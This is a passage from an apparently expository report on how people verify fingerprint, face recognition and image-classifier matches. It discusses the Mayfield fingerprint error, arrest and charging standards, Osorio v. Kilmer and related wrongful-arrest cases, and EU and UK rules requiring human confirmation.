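The panel also thought that knowing Green's conclusion had tainted the later checks. Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his review. Massey declined an interview and had left no notes of his reasoning. The investigators did not find enough evidence to blame the FBI's verification procedure, partly because Moses, who was under no pressure from colleagues in the laboratory, reached the same answer.

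Moses's error is weaker evidence on this point than it seems, because he knew what the FBI had concluded. He was free of office pressure, but he later described his mind shifting "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". So his case cannot show whether an expert who did not know the FBI's answer would have made the same error. The FBI's record suggests that its verifiers rarely disagreed with examiners. Since becoming unit chief in 2001, Wieners had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had made thousands of identifications.

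The Spanish police laboratory did disagree, however, reporting a negative result on 13 April, more than three weeks before the arrest. Two days later, the FBI laboratory told its counterterrorism colleagues that it was "absolutely confident", without first finding out why the Spanish examiners doubted the match or asking a new examiner to look at it.

By then the laboratory also knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. The examiners had not known his religion when they identified him, but Wieners conceded that they might have revisited the identification with more scepticism if it had pointed to someone without that background. What agents learned about Mayfield did not link him to Madrid, but it probably made the examiners less willing to doubt the identification.

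### What the FBI changed

The Inspector General made 18 recommendations. By 2011, the FBI had acted on most of them, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011):

- Examiners must analyse the crime-scene print and record what they see before they look at any known print. If they later rely on a feature they had not marked, they must record it on a separate photograph.
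- An examiner who attributes a difference to distortion must have physical evidence of the distortion, and must be as sure of the explanation as of the identification.
- A supervisor chooses the verifier, whom the original examiner could previously choose, and the verifier must document a separate examination.
- Examiners no longer testify that they are "100% certain".

The FBI also introduced blind verification for the riskiest conclusions, such as a case that rests on one identified print.

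The first change directly addresses what went wrong, because it would have let anyone who compared the two photographs see Green's revisions. But some of the most important recommendations depended on research that the FBI had not finished or not begun. In 2011, it still had no numerical standard for how much agreement between two prints is enough. In an ordinary verification, the second examiner still knew the first one's answer.

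The FBI said that since the Mayfield case it had not issued a report containing known fingerprint errors. That is encouraging, but like the count of wrongful arrests after face matches, it includes only errors that someone discovered. The Mayfield error was discovered only because police in another country had the right man's prints.

### Does the order of a candidate list matter?

*Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment on 23 fingerprint examiners who did not know they were taking part. The examiners received 3,680 candidate lists as part of their normal work and made 55,200 comparisons. The project's report to its funder, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), gives a fuller account.

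The researchers used 160 crime-scene prints of medium or low quality. They produced a list of 10 or 20 candidates for each print, then inserted the matching print into about half of the lists given to examiners. They placed it at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom, so that different examiners saw the same pair of prints in different positions. The examiners had to give a verdict on every candidate. The table shows how often they missed the matching print, by excluding it or calling it inconclusive.

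| Position of the right print | Missed, lists of 10 | Missed, lists of 20 | Missed, all lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 25.8% | 26.6% | 26.2% |
| Near the top | 30.9% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| Near the bottom | 30.3% | 32.2% | 31.3% |
| Bottom | 23.7% | 29.0% | 26.3% |

Overall, the position of the right print did not significantly affect how often examiners missed it, but they spent significantly more time on it when it came first than when it came lower down. They were also more likely to miss it when they compared the prints quickly. Position mattered most in those quick comparisons, where they missed the right print more often if it was lower on the list. Dror and Wertheim acknowledge that the link between speed and misses is a correlation, so it does not prove that examiners who slowed down would make fewer errors.

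False identifications were much rarer, at 49. In 37 of them, the examiner had reported more than one match on the same list, probably by a wrong click, since a list cannot contain more than one true match. The other 12 amount to about one for every 300 lists. False identifications clustered in the first two positions whether or not the probable clicking errors are counted.

Dror and Wertheim blame the ranking, because some of these errors occurred on lists where the right print was further down. If resemblance alone had misled the examiners, they argue, the examiners should have chosen the right print. This does not quite follow, because examiners missed the right print more than a quarter of the time, and the non-matching prints near the top were probably the most similar to the crime-scene print. An examiner who failed to recognise the right print could have picked the next most similar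 one wherever it was on the list.

Two follow-up experiments had mixed results. In the first of these, the researchers shuffled some lists and altered the scores on others. The odds of missing the right print were about 1.5 times as high on the shuffled lists, while the altered scores had no significant effect on misses. False identifications again clustered at the top of the lists. The other experiment varied the order, the scores and the position of the right print together, and position had no significant effect by itself on either misses or time. The ranking probably influences examiners, but these experiments do not establish that the effect is large or consistent.

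The database was also small, with just over 3,000 sets of prints, so the rate of one false identification in 300 lists may be lower than the rate in real searches.

### Known images and new ones

Unlike fingerprint software, software that looks for child sexual abuse images suggests what a file shows, and sometimes no identity is involved. *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material* (Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis, 2021) describes how British police review the files on a seized device.

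First, software looks for images that police already know about. It computes a hash for each file, a short code derived from the file's contents, and compares it with those in a national database, the Child Abuse Image Database. An exact copy of a file always has the same hash. With a modern 256-bit hash, two different files almost never share one. If 10 million files on a device were compared with 10 million in a database, the expected number of accidental matches would be about 10^14 / 2^256, or roughly 10^-63. A face search cannot come close to this accuracy, because it has to match different photographs of a person, which are never the same file.

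An exact hash fails to match an image if even one pixel has changed. Some systems use hashes that tolerate small changes, such as resizing, but these also produce some false matches. Even a perfect match shows only that police have recorded the file before. If an analyst classified it wrongly then, every later match repeats the mistake.

Hashes cannot find new images, so police need a person or a classifier to find them. A classifier is software trained on labelled examples to estimate whether a picture belongs to a category. As with a face search, many of its flags can be wrong, because most pictures on most devices are legal. If a device held 100,000 new pictures, 100 of them illegal, and a classifier flagged 90% of the illegal ones and 1% of the rest, only about 8% of the flagged pictures would be illegal.

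Online platforms also use such software, and American courts have disagreed about whether an employee must view a flagged file before the police can open it without a warrant.

### Why a person still has to judge

In Britain, an analyst must decide whether a new image shows a child, meaning anyone under 18, and whether it is indecent. An illegal image then goes into one of three legal categories by severity. Both decisions can be hard.

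Age is hardest to judge in older teenagers. Puberty starts at different ages, and some adult websites try to make performers look younger than they are. Kloess and colleagues cite a test in which paediatricians, gynaecologists and forensic pathologists tried to tell whether physically mature young women in legal pornography were adults. The doctors did poorly, and no better than people without medical training. A classifier trained on human estimates of age will probably inherit this uncertainty.

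The legal question depends on context as well as on what the picture shows. A photograph of a naked child may be an innocent family picture. In a survey that Kloess and colleagues cite, American investigators had the most trouble with such pictures and with images of older teenagers. In some cases, they could not decide whether an image met their state's definition, and nobody was arrested.

If an analyst wrongly decides that an image is legal, police may miss a child who is still being abused, while wrongly deciding that it is illegal may expose an innocent person to an extremely damaging accusation.

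Kloess and colleagues had five analysts from a specialist police unit, with 3.5 to 12 years of experience, independently classify 100 files. The analysts' agreement was moderate to good on age and very good on the legal category. The head of the unit had chosen the files to cover a range of ages and categories, all from cases that had ended in conviction, so the test contained few of the innocent pictures that fill an ordinary device.

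An earlier study by the same team used police staff outside a forensic unit. Pairs of them looked at between 1,212 and 2,233 images and agreed on 87% to 95%. Those percentages are less reassuring than they look, because two people who both call most images legal will often agree by chance. If each called 90% of images legal at random, they would agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

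κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance. With *c* at 0.82, agreement of 87% gives a kappa of about 0.28 and 95% gives about 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. The true value of *c* depends on the mix of images, so these are only examples of how much the correction can matter.

All five analysts might also agree and be wrong, for example by mistaking the same 19-year-old for a 16-year-old. In the Mayfield case, Daoud's prints eventually showed who was right, but police often cannot learn the age of a person in a picture without identifying that person.

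### The case for fewer people looking

The strongest argument for automating this work is that viewing images of child abuse day after day can harm analysts. A single suspect may have thousands or even millions of pictures, and viewing a million at two seconds each would take about 556 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work. Hash matching spares analysts from seeing known images again, with almost no loss of accuracy if the original classification was right.

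Any further reduction in viewing weakens the human check. Suppose a classifier sets aside 900,000 of the million pictures as legal, and an analyst checks a random 300 of them and finds nothing illegal. By the usual rule of thumb, up to 1% of the discarded pictures, or 9,000, could still be illegal. Finding nothing illegal in a sample of 3,000 would reduce that limit to 900, but the analyst would have to view ten times as many pictures. A second opinion also adds to the viewing, because another person must see the picture.

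Police could instead show analysts small or blurred versions, but Kloess and colleagues note that thumbnails and low-resolution pictures make age harder to judge. Removing detail protects analysts but can also leave them relying mainly on the software's verdict, and people who judged masked faces were more influenced by a verdict.

This makes full review harder to defend here than in a face search, where looking through 50 custody photographs does an operator no comparable harm. A higher risk of missing some images is reasonable when a device already contains many known ones, since the extra images may not change the charge. The risk is much harder to accept if a new image might be the only sign of a child in danger. It is also harder to accept if the prosecution depends on a few borderline pictures, which somebody then has to examine properly.

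### What carries over to faces

The Mayfield case is the closest parallel to a face search. Alvi Choudhury's arrest in Southampton seems to have followed the same pattern, except that in Mayfield's case specialists with a formal method examined the Madrid print. Those specialists agreed and were wrong, so two police officers who agree about a face can be wrong too.

Circular reasoning is probably a problem with faces too. An operator who compares a blurred face with a sharp custody photograph may start to see a scar from the photograph in the shadows of the footage. The FBI's remedy is harder to apply here, though. A fingerprint has separate points that an examiner can mark before the search, and they do not change over a lifetime. A face changes with age, expression and lighting, and many of its recognisable features have no obvious point to mark.

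Error rates from fingerprint examination do not transfer to face matching. Examiners in the first fingerprint experiment made 12 false identifications, excluding probable misclicks, in more than 53,000 comparisons with the wrong person's print. Howard and colleagues' volunteers accepted 19% of strangers' faces as matches when they were shown no verdict. The tests differed greatly in difficulty, but fingerprint examiners also work in a profession that treats a false identification as its worst error, and they missed over a quarter of true matches.

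A licence-plate reader's match is much simpler to check. An officer can compare the plate in the photograph, character by character, with the one on the list. This catches a misreading by the software in seconds, but it does not catch an outdated entry for a stolen car that police have already returned. Nobody can check a face this way, because faces have no agreed set of characters to compare.

Police also treat uncertain fingerprint and face matches in opposite ways. In 2011, the FBI's laboratory refused to tell investigators when an inconclusive print shared some features with a suspect's, except in national security cases, because it feared bias and a wrongful arrest. Face search systems are designed to give investigators uncertain matches.

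## What must a person confirm before an arrest or a charge?

Police can follow up an uncertain match freely, because an enquiry usually does the candidate little harm. An arrest takes away the candidate's liberty, and a charge can keep him in jail for months, so the law requires a person to have reasons first. An officer needs grounds for the arrest that a judge can examine, and a prosecutor needs evidence that could persuade a court to convict. If they get it wrong, the candidate can make them explain the decision in a courtroom or a lawsuit, whereas he cannot cross-examine a similarity score.

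### Grounds for an arrest

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires searches and seizures, including arrests, to be reasonable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, this ordinarily means that police need a warrant and probable cause. Police may arrest someone in a public place for a serious crime without a warrant, but they still need probable cause. In *Beck v. Ohio* (1964), the Supreme Court defined probable cause as reasonably trustworthy information that would lead a prudent person to believe that the suspect had committed an offence.

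Probable cause does not require guilt to be more likely than not, and American courts refuse to express it as a percentage. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car with three men in it, and none of them admitted owning the drugs. The Supreme Court upheld the arrest of one of them, reasoning that the men were probably acting together. If only one man had owned the drugs and nothing showed which one, each would have had a one-in-three chance of being the owner.

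By that standard, some face matches look strong enough for an arrest. In the worked example of the shop robbery, 82% of candidates were the right person when the software wrongly returned one stranger in every 100 million comparisons. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a drug-sniffing dog's alert can establish probable cause if the dog has done well in controlled tests, even without full records of its mistakes on the street. Police could argue that a match from software with excellent results in government tests should count for at least as much as a dog's alert.

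The comparison with a drug dog's alert is weak because a dog sniffs one car, while a face search compares a picture with millions of strangers. Even a low error rate per comparison can therefore produce mostly wrong candidates. The suspect in *Harris* could also challenge the alert by showing that the dog's training did not resemble the conditions of the search. Someone arrested after a face search with a grainy picture could in principle make the same challenge, but there may be no tests of the software on similar pictures. The main reason not to arrest on a match alone is therefore that police do not know how likely the match is to be right. If they did, the objection would be much weaker.

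England and Wales set a lower standard for arrest. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, an officer without a warrant needs reasonable grounds to suspect somebody of an offence and reasonable grounds to believe that the arrest is necessary, for instance to allow a prompt investigation. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1997), a case about a similar power in terrorism law, the House of Lords held that the arresting officer must personally hold the suspicion. An order from a superior is not enough, although the officer may rely on a briefing from colleagues.

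An officer who arrests a man only because a system flagged his face, without forming any suspicion of his own, would probably fail that test. But an officer who honestly believes an operator's report that the faces match might pass it. The law of arrest does not clearly require corroboration, which may be why forces rely so heavily on guidance to require it. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury in Southampton after officers compared the pictures themselves, so he would have to argue that their belief was unreasonable.

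### Evidence for a charge

The Crown Prosecution Service charges a suspect only if the case passes the two-stage Full Code Test. At the evidential stage, the prosecutor asks whether there is a realistic prospect of conviction, meaning that an objective, impartial and reasonable jury or court, properly directed on the law, would be more likely than not to convict. The prosecutor must consider whether the evidence is admissible, reliable and credible, and what the defence is likely to say. At the public interest stage, the prosecutor asks whether a prosecution is justified.

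A 60% chance that a candidate is the robber would not pass the evidential stage, where the prosecutor has to predict what a reasonable jury would do with the evidence it could lawfully hear. A jury must be sure of guilt before it convicts, so a reasonable jury that thought the defendant only 60% likely to be guilty would nearly always acquit him.

In serious cases where there are substantial grounds to object to bail, prosecutors can use the Threshold Test to charge a suspect before the evidence is complete. The prosecutor needs reasonable grounds to suspect the person and must expect to obtain further evidence that would satisfy the Full Code Test. A face match might contribute to the suspicion, but the prosecutor would also have to say what further evidence was likely.

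| Decision | United States | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | Probable cause to believe that the person committed a crime | Reasonable grounds to suspect the person, and to believe that the arrest is necessary |
| Charge | Probable cause as a minimum | A conviction more likely than not, and a prosecution in the public interest |
| Conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Proof that makes the jury or magistrates sure |

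The minimum for a charge is much lower in the United States, where probable cause is enough. The Justice Department asks more of federal prosecutors, who should bring a charge only if they expect the admissible evidence to be sufficient for a conviction. In federal felony cases and in many states, a grand jury must also approve the charge. This panel of citizens normally hears only the prosecution's side, so it may have no way of knowing if an officer has overstated a match.

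### Osorio v. Kilmer

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky directly considered what a person must confirm before an arrest. The case began on 30 August 2024, when a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller thought the man's Texas driving licence was fake and refused. A camera recorded his uncovered face.

Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the video through face recognition software, which returned a police mugshot and a Facebook profile in the name of Yony Smith Npoles Charon. According to *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an article on the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial, Kilmer concluded that the profile belonged to the man in the mugshot, Alain Vizcay Osorio, but the record does not show why. In the images filed with the court, both were Black men with facial hair, but they differed in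 head shape, haircut, features and skin tone.

To get an arrest warrant, Kilmer swore that he had found the mugshot with investigative tools, compared it with the video and seen that the men matched. He did not mention face recognition. Police arrested Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, in Florida on 9 January 2025, and he stayed in custody until he got bail in Kentucky on 24 January. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case permanently on 7 May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man in the video presented the cheque.

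Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer asked the court to rule for him on the written claims, before either side had gathered evidence. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused and held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to a Reuters report quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

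A warrant that looks valid normally protects an officer against a claim of false arrest. The protection fails if the officer knowingly or recklessly made misleading statements to obtain the warrant and the rest of the application would not have established probable cause. Meredith found that only the reference to investigative tools and the claimed match between the pictures connected Osorio to the bank, while the rest of the application described the crime. The judge saw "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had explained how he came to suspect Osorio.

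Kilmer relied on an earlier appeal decision holding that an officer's failure to verify information does not by itself make an arrest unlawful. Meredith distinguished that case because nobody in it had accused the officer of misleading a judge, and because the information came from an FBI file. He considered failing to check the FBI's work materially different from failing to corroborate AI output.

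Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from personal liability unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. He argued that Osorio had cited no case against relying on face recognition alone. Meredith answered that courts had already forbidden officers to base probable cause on unreliable evidence or to obtain arrests with recklessly false statements. He thought any reasonable officer would have known better even without those precedents.

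To illustrate this, the judge imagined a detective who consults a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions, about each person he passes in the street. When the toy gives a positive answer, the detective applies for an arrest warrant and swears that he used investigative tools. Meredith accepted that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but found that trusting either without question was much the same in principle.

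The comparison illustrates the problem with blind trust well, but it understates the software's value. Unlike a random answer, which carries no information, a match can be strong evidence even when most candidates are wrong. Meredith's decision is easier to defend on the basis of Kilmer's conduct. He allegedly looked for no other evidence connecting Osorio to the bank and did not tell the judge where the name had come from.

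The decision is also provisional. Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true, and he noted that the evidence might later entitle Kilmer to immunity. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The judge gave him 14 days to answer the amended complaint and set a hearing on the timetable for 19 November 2026. The decision may persuade other judges but does not bind them, because it comes from a trial court.

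The decision also leaves open what counts as corroboration. Kilmer had sworn that he compared the pictures himself, so on paper a person had verified the match. Meredith did not treat this as independent judgment, and the visible differences between the two men made that conclusion easy. The case would be harder if the wrongly matched person resembled the offender. The decision gives less guidance on whether it would then be enough for an officer to study the two faces carefully and agree with the software in good faith.

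### When a witness agrees with the software

An earlier case in Detroit shows how little evidence beyond a face recognition match may be enough for an arrest. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that police ran petrol station video through face recognition and put Porcha Woodruff's photograph in a lineup, where the carjacking victim picked her. Police arrested her in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and held her for 10 hours. They later admitted that she was the wrong person.

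Judge Judith Levy found much about the arrest troubling, but in August 2025 she dismissed the lawsuit against the officer who had prepared the warrant. She found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, and that the officer did not immediately know of anything that would have ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. The lawyer argued that investigators should have investigated further and said he planned to appeal.

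Woodruff's case, unlike Osorio's, had a witness. American courts have long treated an eyewitness identification as strong grounds for an arrest, which makes sense when police have other reasons to suspect the person in the lineup. But after a face search has picked out a lookalike, a witness's choice may only double the odds that the match is right, as in the worked example. Doubling the odds would raise an 82% chance to about 90%, but a 4% chance to only about 8%.

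Neither the officer nor the judge could have known which of these figures was closer to the truth in Woodruff's case. That uncertainty is a reason to look for other kinds of evidence, but it does not prove that the officer acted unreasonably under the law at the time. An officer who corroborates a match only with a witness's identification can therefore follow the rule against arresting on a match alone and still have a very weak case.

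### What the judge who signs the warrant can see

A judge deciding on a warrant usually has only the officer's sworn statement, so the judge's check depends on what the officer includes. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can challenge a warrant by showing that the officer lied or was reckless about the truth. The court then asks whether the statement would still have justified the warrant without the false parts. Many courts also apply this test to important omissions by adding the missing facts.

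Robert Dillon, the Florida man whom software had returned as a "93% match", relies on omissions in his own lawsuit. He lived in Fort Myers, and police suspected him of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, on the other side of the state. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on his behalf, lists facts that the officer allegedly knew and left out:

- The picture used for the search was poor.
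- A search of a licence-plate database indicated that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county around the time of the incident.
- The suspect was supposedly a regular at the restaurant, which was hardly possible for somebody who lived in Fort Myers.
- Dillon had vehemently denied the accusation.
- Some of his distinctive physical features differed from the suspect's.

These are allegations, and the officer may dispute what they say he knew. If they are true, police had done useful checks and the results pointed away from Dillon. These checks would have protected Dillon only if the officer had considered the evidence against the match as well as the evidence for it, and had told the judge about both.

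The same problem arose in an Ohio criminal case. Cleveland police searched the home of Qeyeon Tolbert, a homicide suspect, with a warrant based on an identification. NACDL's *State v. Tolbert*, a case summary from the American association of criminal defence lawyers, argues that the detective presented the identification as positive and hid that it came from a Clearview search. The trial judge excluded the evidence from the home search. The appeals court then ordered him to reconsider because he had not properly stated his reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scrutinize Facial Recognition Tech in Warrant, Ohio Court Orders*. That order did not settle whether police must disclose a face search when they apply for a warrant.

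### State laws against arrest on a match alone

Several American states have turned the usual police policy into law, so that an officer who arrests on a match alone breaks a statute as well as a departmental rule. The wording varies:

| State | Rule for police |
|---|---|
| Maine | Without other evidence, a match does not establish probable cause for an arrest or a search. |
| Washington | A match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause, but police can combine it with other lawfully obtained evidence. |
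| Colorado | A match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause. |
| Alabama | A match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause or an arrest. |
| Maryland | A match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause or a positive identification, and the supporting evidence must come from an independent source. |
| Virginia | Police cannot use a match to establish probable cause in an application for a search or arrest warrant. |

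The "sole basis" rules would have covered Osorio's arrest, since the detective allegedly had no other evidence. They would probably not have helped Woodruff, because police could point to the witness. Maryland's requirement of independently obtained evidence is stricter on paper. A court could decide that a lineup built around the match is not independent, or it could take "independent" to mean only that another person provided the evidence.

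Virginia's rule is the strictest, because police must justify the warrant entirely with other evidence. But if the application mentions only that a witness picked the suspect from a lineup, the judge may not learn that software had chosen the suspect because he resembled the offender. The judge could then give the witness's choice far more weight than it deserves. A better rule might require officers to disclose the software search but forbid them to count it towards probable cause.

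Kentucky, where Osorio's case arose, has a model policy for its police forces. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet lets forces use only software that NIST has evaluated. The policy calls for a minimum accuracy in all demographic groups but lets each force fill in the percentage. Forces must also keep records of their examinations and follow the rules on evidence that favours the defence. Accurate software could prevent some bad matches, but it would not have made Kilmer check where Osorio was on the day.

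More states may follow. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026), a law review article, proposes regulating the technology through warrants, which would add a check before police run a search. Such warrants would stop some unjustified searches, but a judge who approves a search beforehand cannot know whether the resulting match will be correct.

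A federal law could also remove the state rules. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) criticises a proposed national framework that would override state AI laws without setting a minimum standard for police. Whether a rule on probable cause counts as an AI law would depend on the final text. If it does, people in Maryland or Virginia would have to rely on the Constitution, and they would need more decisions like Meredith's to know what it requires.

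### Files that nobody has opened

American courts have argued longer about human verification in cases involving child sexual abuse images. Online companies compare users' files with lists of hashes of known images and report the matches to a national clearing house, which passes them to the police. Often no one at the company opens the reported file, because an employee had already judged an identical image to be illegal. The courts disagree about whether a police officer may then open the file without a warrant.

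The dispute depends on the private search doctrine. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a parcel company opened a damaged package and found white powder. The Supreme Court allowed federal agents to examine the contents without a warrant because the employees had already exposed them and the agents were virtually certain to find nothing else of significance. But agents who go beyond the private search need a warrant.

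In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had flagged four images attached to Luke Wilson's emails, but no one at Google or the clearing house had opened them. A San Diego officer opened them without a warrant and used what he saw to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that opening the images was an unlawful search and overturned Wilson's conviction. Google had told the police only that the files matched a category of illegal image, so the officer went further than Google had when he opened them and saw what they showed.

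California had also prosecuted Wilson over the same emails, and a state appeals court had upheld the officer's search in 2020. Two other federal appeals courts had reached similar conclusions. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit held that an officer who opened files flagged by Microsoft's software was only confirming what the company had found. The Sixth Circuit agreed in *United States v. Miller* (2020) because it considered hash matching reliable enough to make the officer virtually certain of what the files contained.

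The Second Circuit, which covers New York, agreed with the Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Maher* (2024). But it let the prosecution use the evidence because the police had reasonably believed that they were acting lawfully.

The courts that allow the search are probably right about exact hashes, where the main risk is that the employee who viewed the original image misjudged it. Their argument is weaker for systems such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, used in *Reddick*, which is designed to match altered copies as well as exact ones. It should fail for a classifier that flags images nobody has seen before, because most of its flags can be wrong.

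The Ninth Circuit's argument holds whatever the error rate. Knowing that a file belongs to a category is different from knowing its contents, which the Fourth Amendment protects. Respecting that protection adds little burden, because police can ask a judge for a warrant to open the file, and the hash match will usually establish probable cause even if no person has verified it. Judges can therefore accept a machine's result as grounds for a search when they have good reason to think it is nearly always right, which they do not have for a face match from a street camera.

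### Two people in the European Union

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act has the most explicit requirement for human confirmation. It forbids anyone to act on an identification from a remote biometric system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Remote systems identify people at a distance without their taking part, so the rule covers police face searches but not passport gates.

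The requirement for two people does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Each member state can therefore exempt its police, although the Act's duty to have some effective human oversight remains.

By a rough calculation, agreement from one person as accurate as Howard and colleagues' volunteers raises the chance that a candidate is the offender from 4% to about 11%. If two such people judged the face independently, their agreement would multiply the original odds by about 8.3 (0.72² / 0.25²) and raise the chance to about 27%. Police might object because the pair would accept only about half of the true matches (0.72²), compared with 72% for one person. Agreement between trained examiners should raise the chance further, and they should accept more of the true matches.

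The gain disappears if the second person just accepts the first one's answer. The Act calls for separate verification, but its introductory text suggests that automatic log entries for the two checks could be enough. Two clicks under two names would create those entries even if the second person had not looked carefully.

For retrospective searches, Article 26(10) bars police from taking any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. Police must also link each use to a specific offence and obtain approval from a judge or an independent authority within 48 hours at the latest. They do not need approval for the first identification of a possible suspect from objective facts directly linked to the crime. The search for the shop robber would probably fall under this exception, so no judge would review it before police had a name.

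These rules will not apply to face searches and similar high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act's limits on live recognition by police have applied since February 2025 and include a ban on adverse decisions based solely on the system's output.

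Until then, the main European protection for people found through a retrospective search is the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which governs how police handle personal data. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A state can allow exceptions by law, with safeguards that include at least the right to human intervention.

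Because a person nearly always gives final approval, much depends on when a decision counts as solely automated. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar ban in general data protection law, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision where a lender relied heavily on the score when deciding on a contract. If courts read the police rules the same way, an officer who habitually accepts the software's first candidate would not satisfy them merely by signing the form.

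The Court of Justice also explained why human review matters in its 2022 ruling on airline passenger data, which European police compare with databases and risk criteria. It noted that when officers individually reviewed the automated matches from 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six were wrong. The court required states to give reviewing officers clear rules for deciding whether a match is correct. The AI Act sets no comparable criteria for comparing faces.

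### The British plan

Britain has no statute specifically about police face recognition. General data protection law applies, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. The duty to corroborate a face match comes from guidance.

The government intends to legislate. In November 2026, it responded to a public consultation that had closed in February, and in Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) it promises specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies. A new independent body would take over the work of the existing regulators, monitor compliance and enforce standards. Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the accompanying announcement, describes it as a watchdog for current and future technologies.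 It could pause deployments, according to Biometric Update, and forces would have to show independent evidence that their software does not discriminate by age, sex or race.

The consultation drew 13,845 responses, and a consistent theme was that police should use the technology only in exceptional cases, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. The government agrees that each use must be necessary, proportionate and justified. It would consider the scale of the deployment and its effect on people's rights as well as the seriousness of the crime.

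These are mostly conditions for starting a search, and would not by themselves stop an officer from arresting the wrong person after a justified search. Independent testing would help more directly, because it would give investigators some idea of how often the software is wrong, if the tests use realistic pictures.

Computer Weekly's *Civil society* reports that 12 rights groups have also called for police to use only lawfully obtained, up-to-date images in retrospective searches, and for a ban on searching with composites such as police sketches. A sketch contains the witness's errors, so someone who matches it may not look much like the offender.

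William Webster, who advises on these technologies as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but found it short of detail. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks which safeguards Parliament will write into the act and which it will leave to a code of practice, and what "meaningful oversight" will look like in practice. He also questions whether the new body will have enough resources.

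His question about the code matters for corroboration because, if the act itself required evidence beyond the match, a wrongly arrested person could argue that the police had broken the law. A code would be easier to update, but the effect of breaching it would depend on what the act said. Ministers have promised to put the framework in a Police Reform Bill, which the King's Speech confirmed in May 2026. The government had not yet introduced the bill when Webster published his statement on 17 November. Eight days later, the Home Affairs Committee opened a wider inquiry, and its *New inquiry* (2026) includes concerns about bias in face recognition.

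### What prosecutors keep for themselves

Prosecutors have begun to use AI for tasks such as summarising documents. The Crown Prosecution Service says such tools may support its staff while people continue to make the legal decisions. In the United States, White House memorandum M-25-21, which covers the Justice Department, gave federal agencies a year from April 2025 to put safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The safeguards include testing before use, staff training, and human oversight.

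Some prosecutors have also restricted police use of AI. In 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept reports drafted by AI. Officers must swear that their reports are true, and the office worried that they might swear to an error they had missed. As with the arrest rules, the principle is that the person who signs has to know the facts.

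Rules that reserve the charging decision for a prosecutor do little about a face match in a police file. A prosecutor who uses no AI may still be deciding whether to charge a suspect whom the software chose. The file may describe the suspect only as someone police identified through their enquiries, as Kilmer's sworn statement did.

The prosecutor could ask how police first came to suspect the person, then set aside the match and any other evidence that depends on the suspect's resemblance to the offender. If the remaining evidence offers a realistic prospect of conviction, a mistake by the software is unlikely to matter much. In the Fargo case against Angela Lipps, the publicly known evidence rested almost entirely on resemblance, and little would have remained after this step.

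In Reno, the city prosecutor's office doubted Jason Killinger's identification and referred the case to Detective Monique Sheahan. She watched body-camera footage of the man the casino had banned and saw that he was not Killinger, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. She also found no evidence for the arresting officer's theory that a state licensing office employee had helped Killinger get a false licence.

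The footage let Sheahan compare Killinger with the banned man without relying on the alert. The alerts were poor evidence. The casino's security director said about 10% were false, while a former guard said close to half were and described false matches with similarity scores of 100%. Court records show that the police department told Sheahan not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest had been wrongful.

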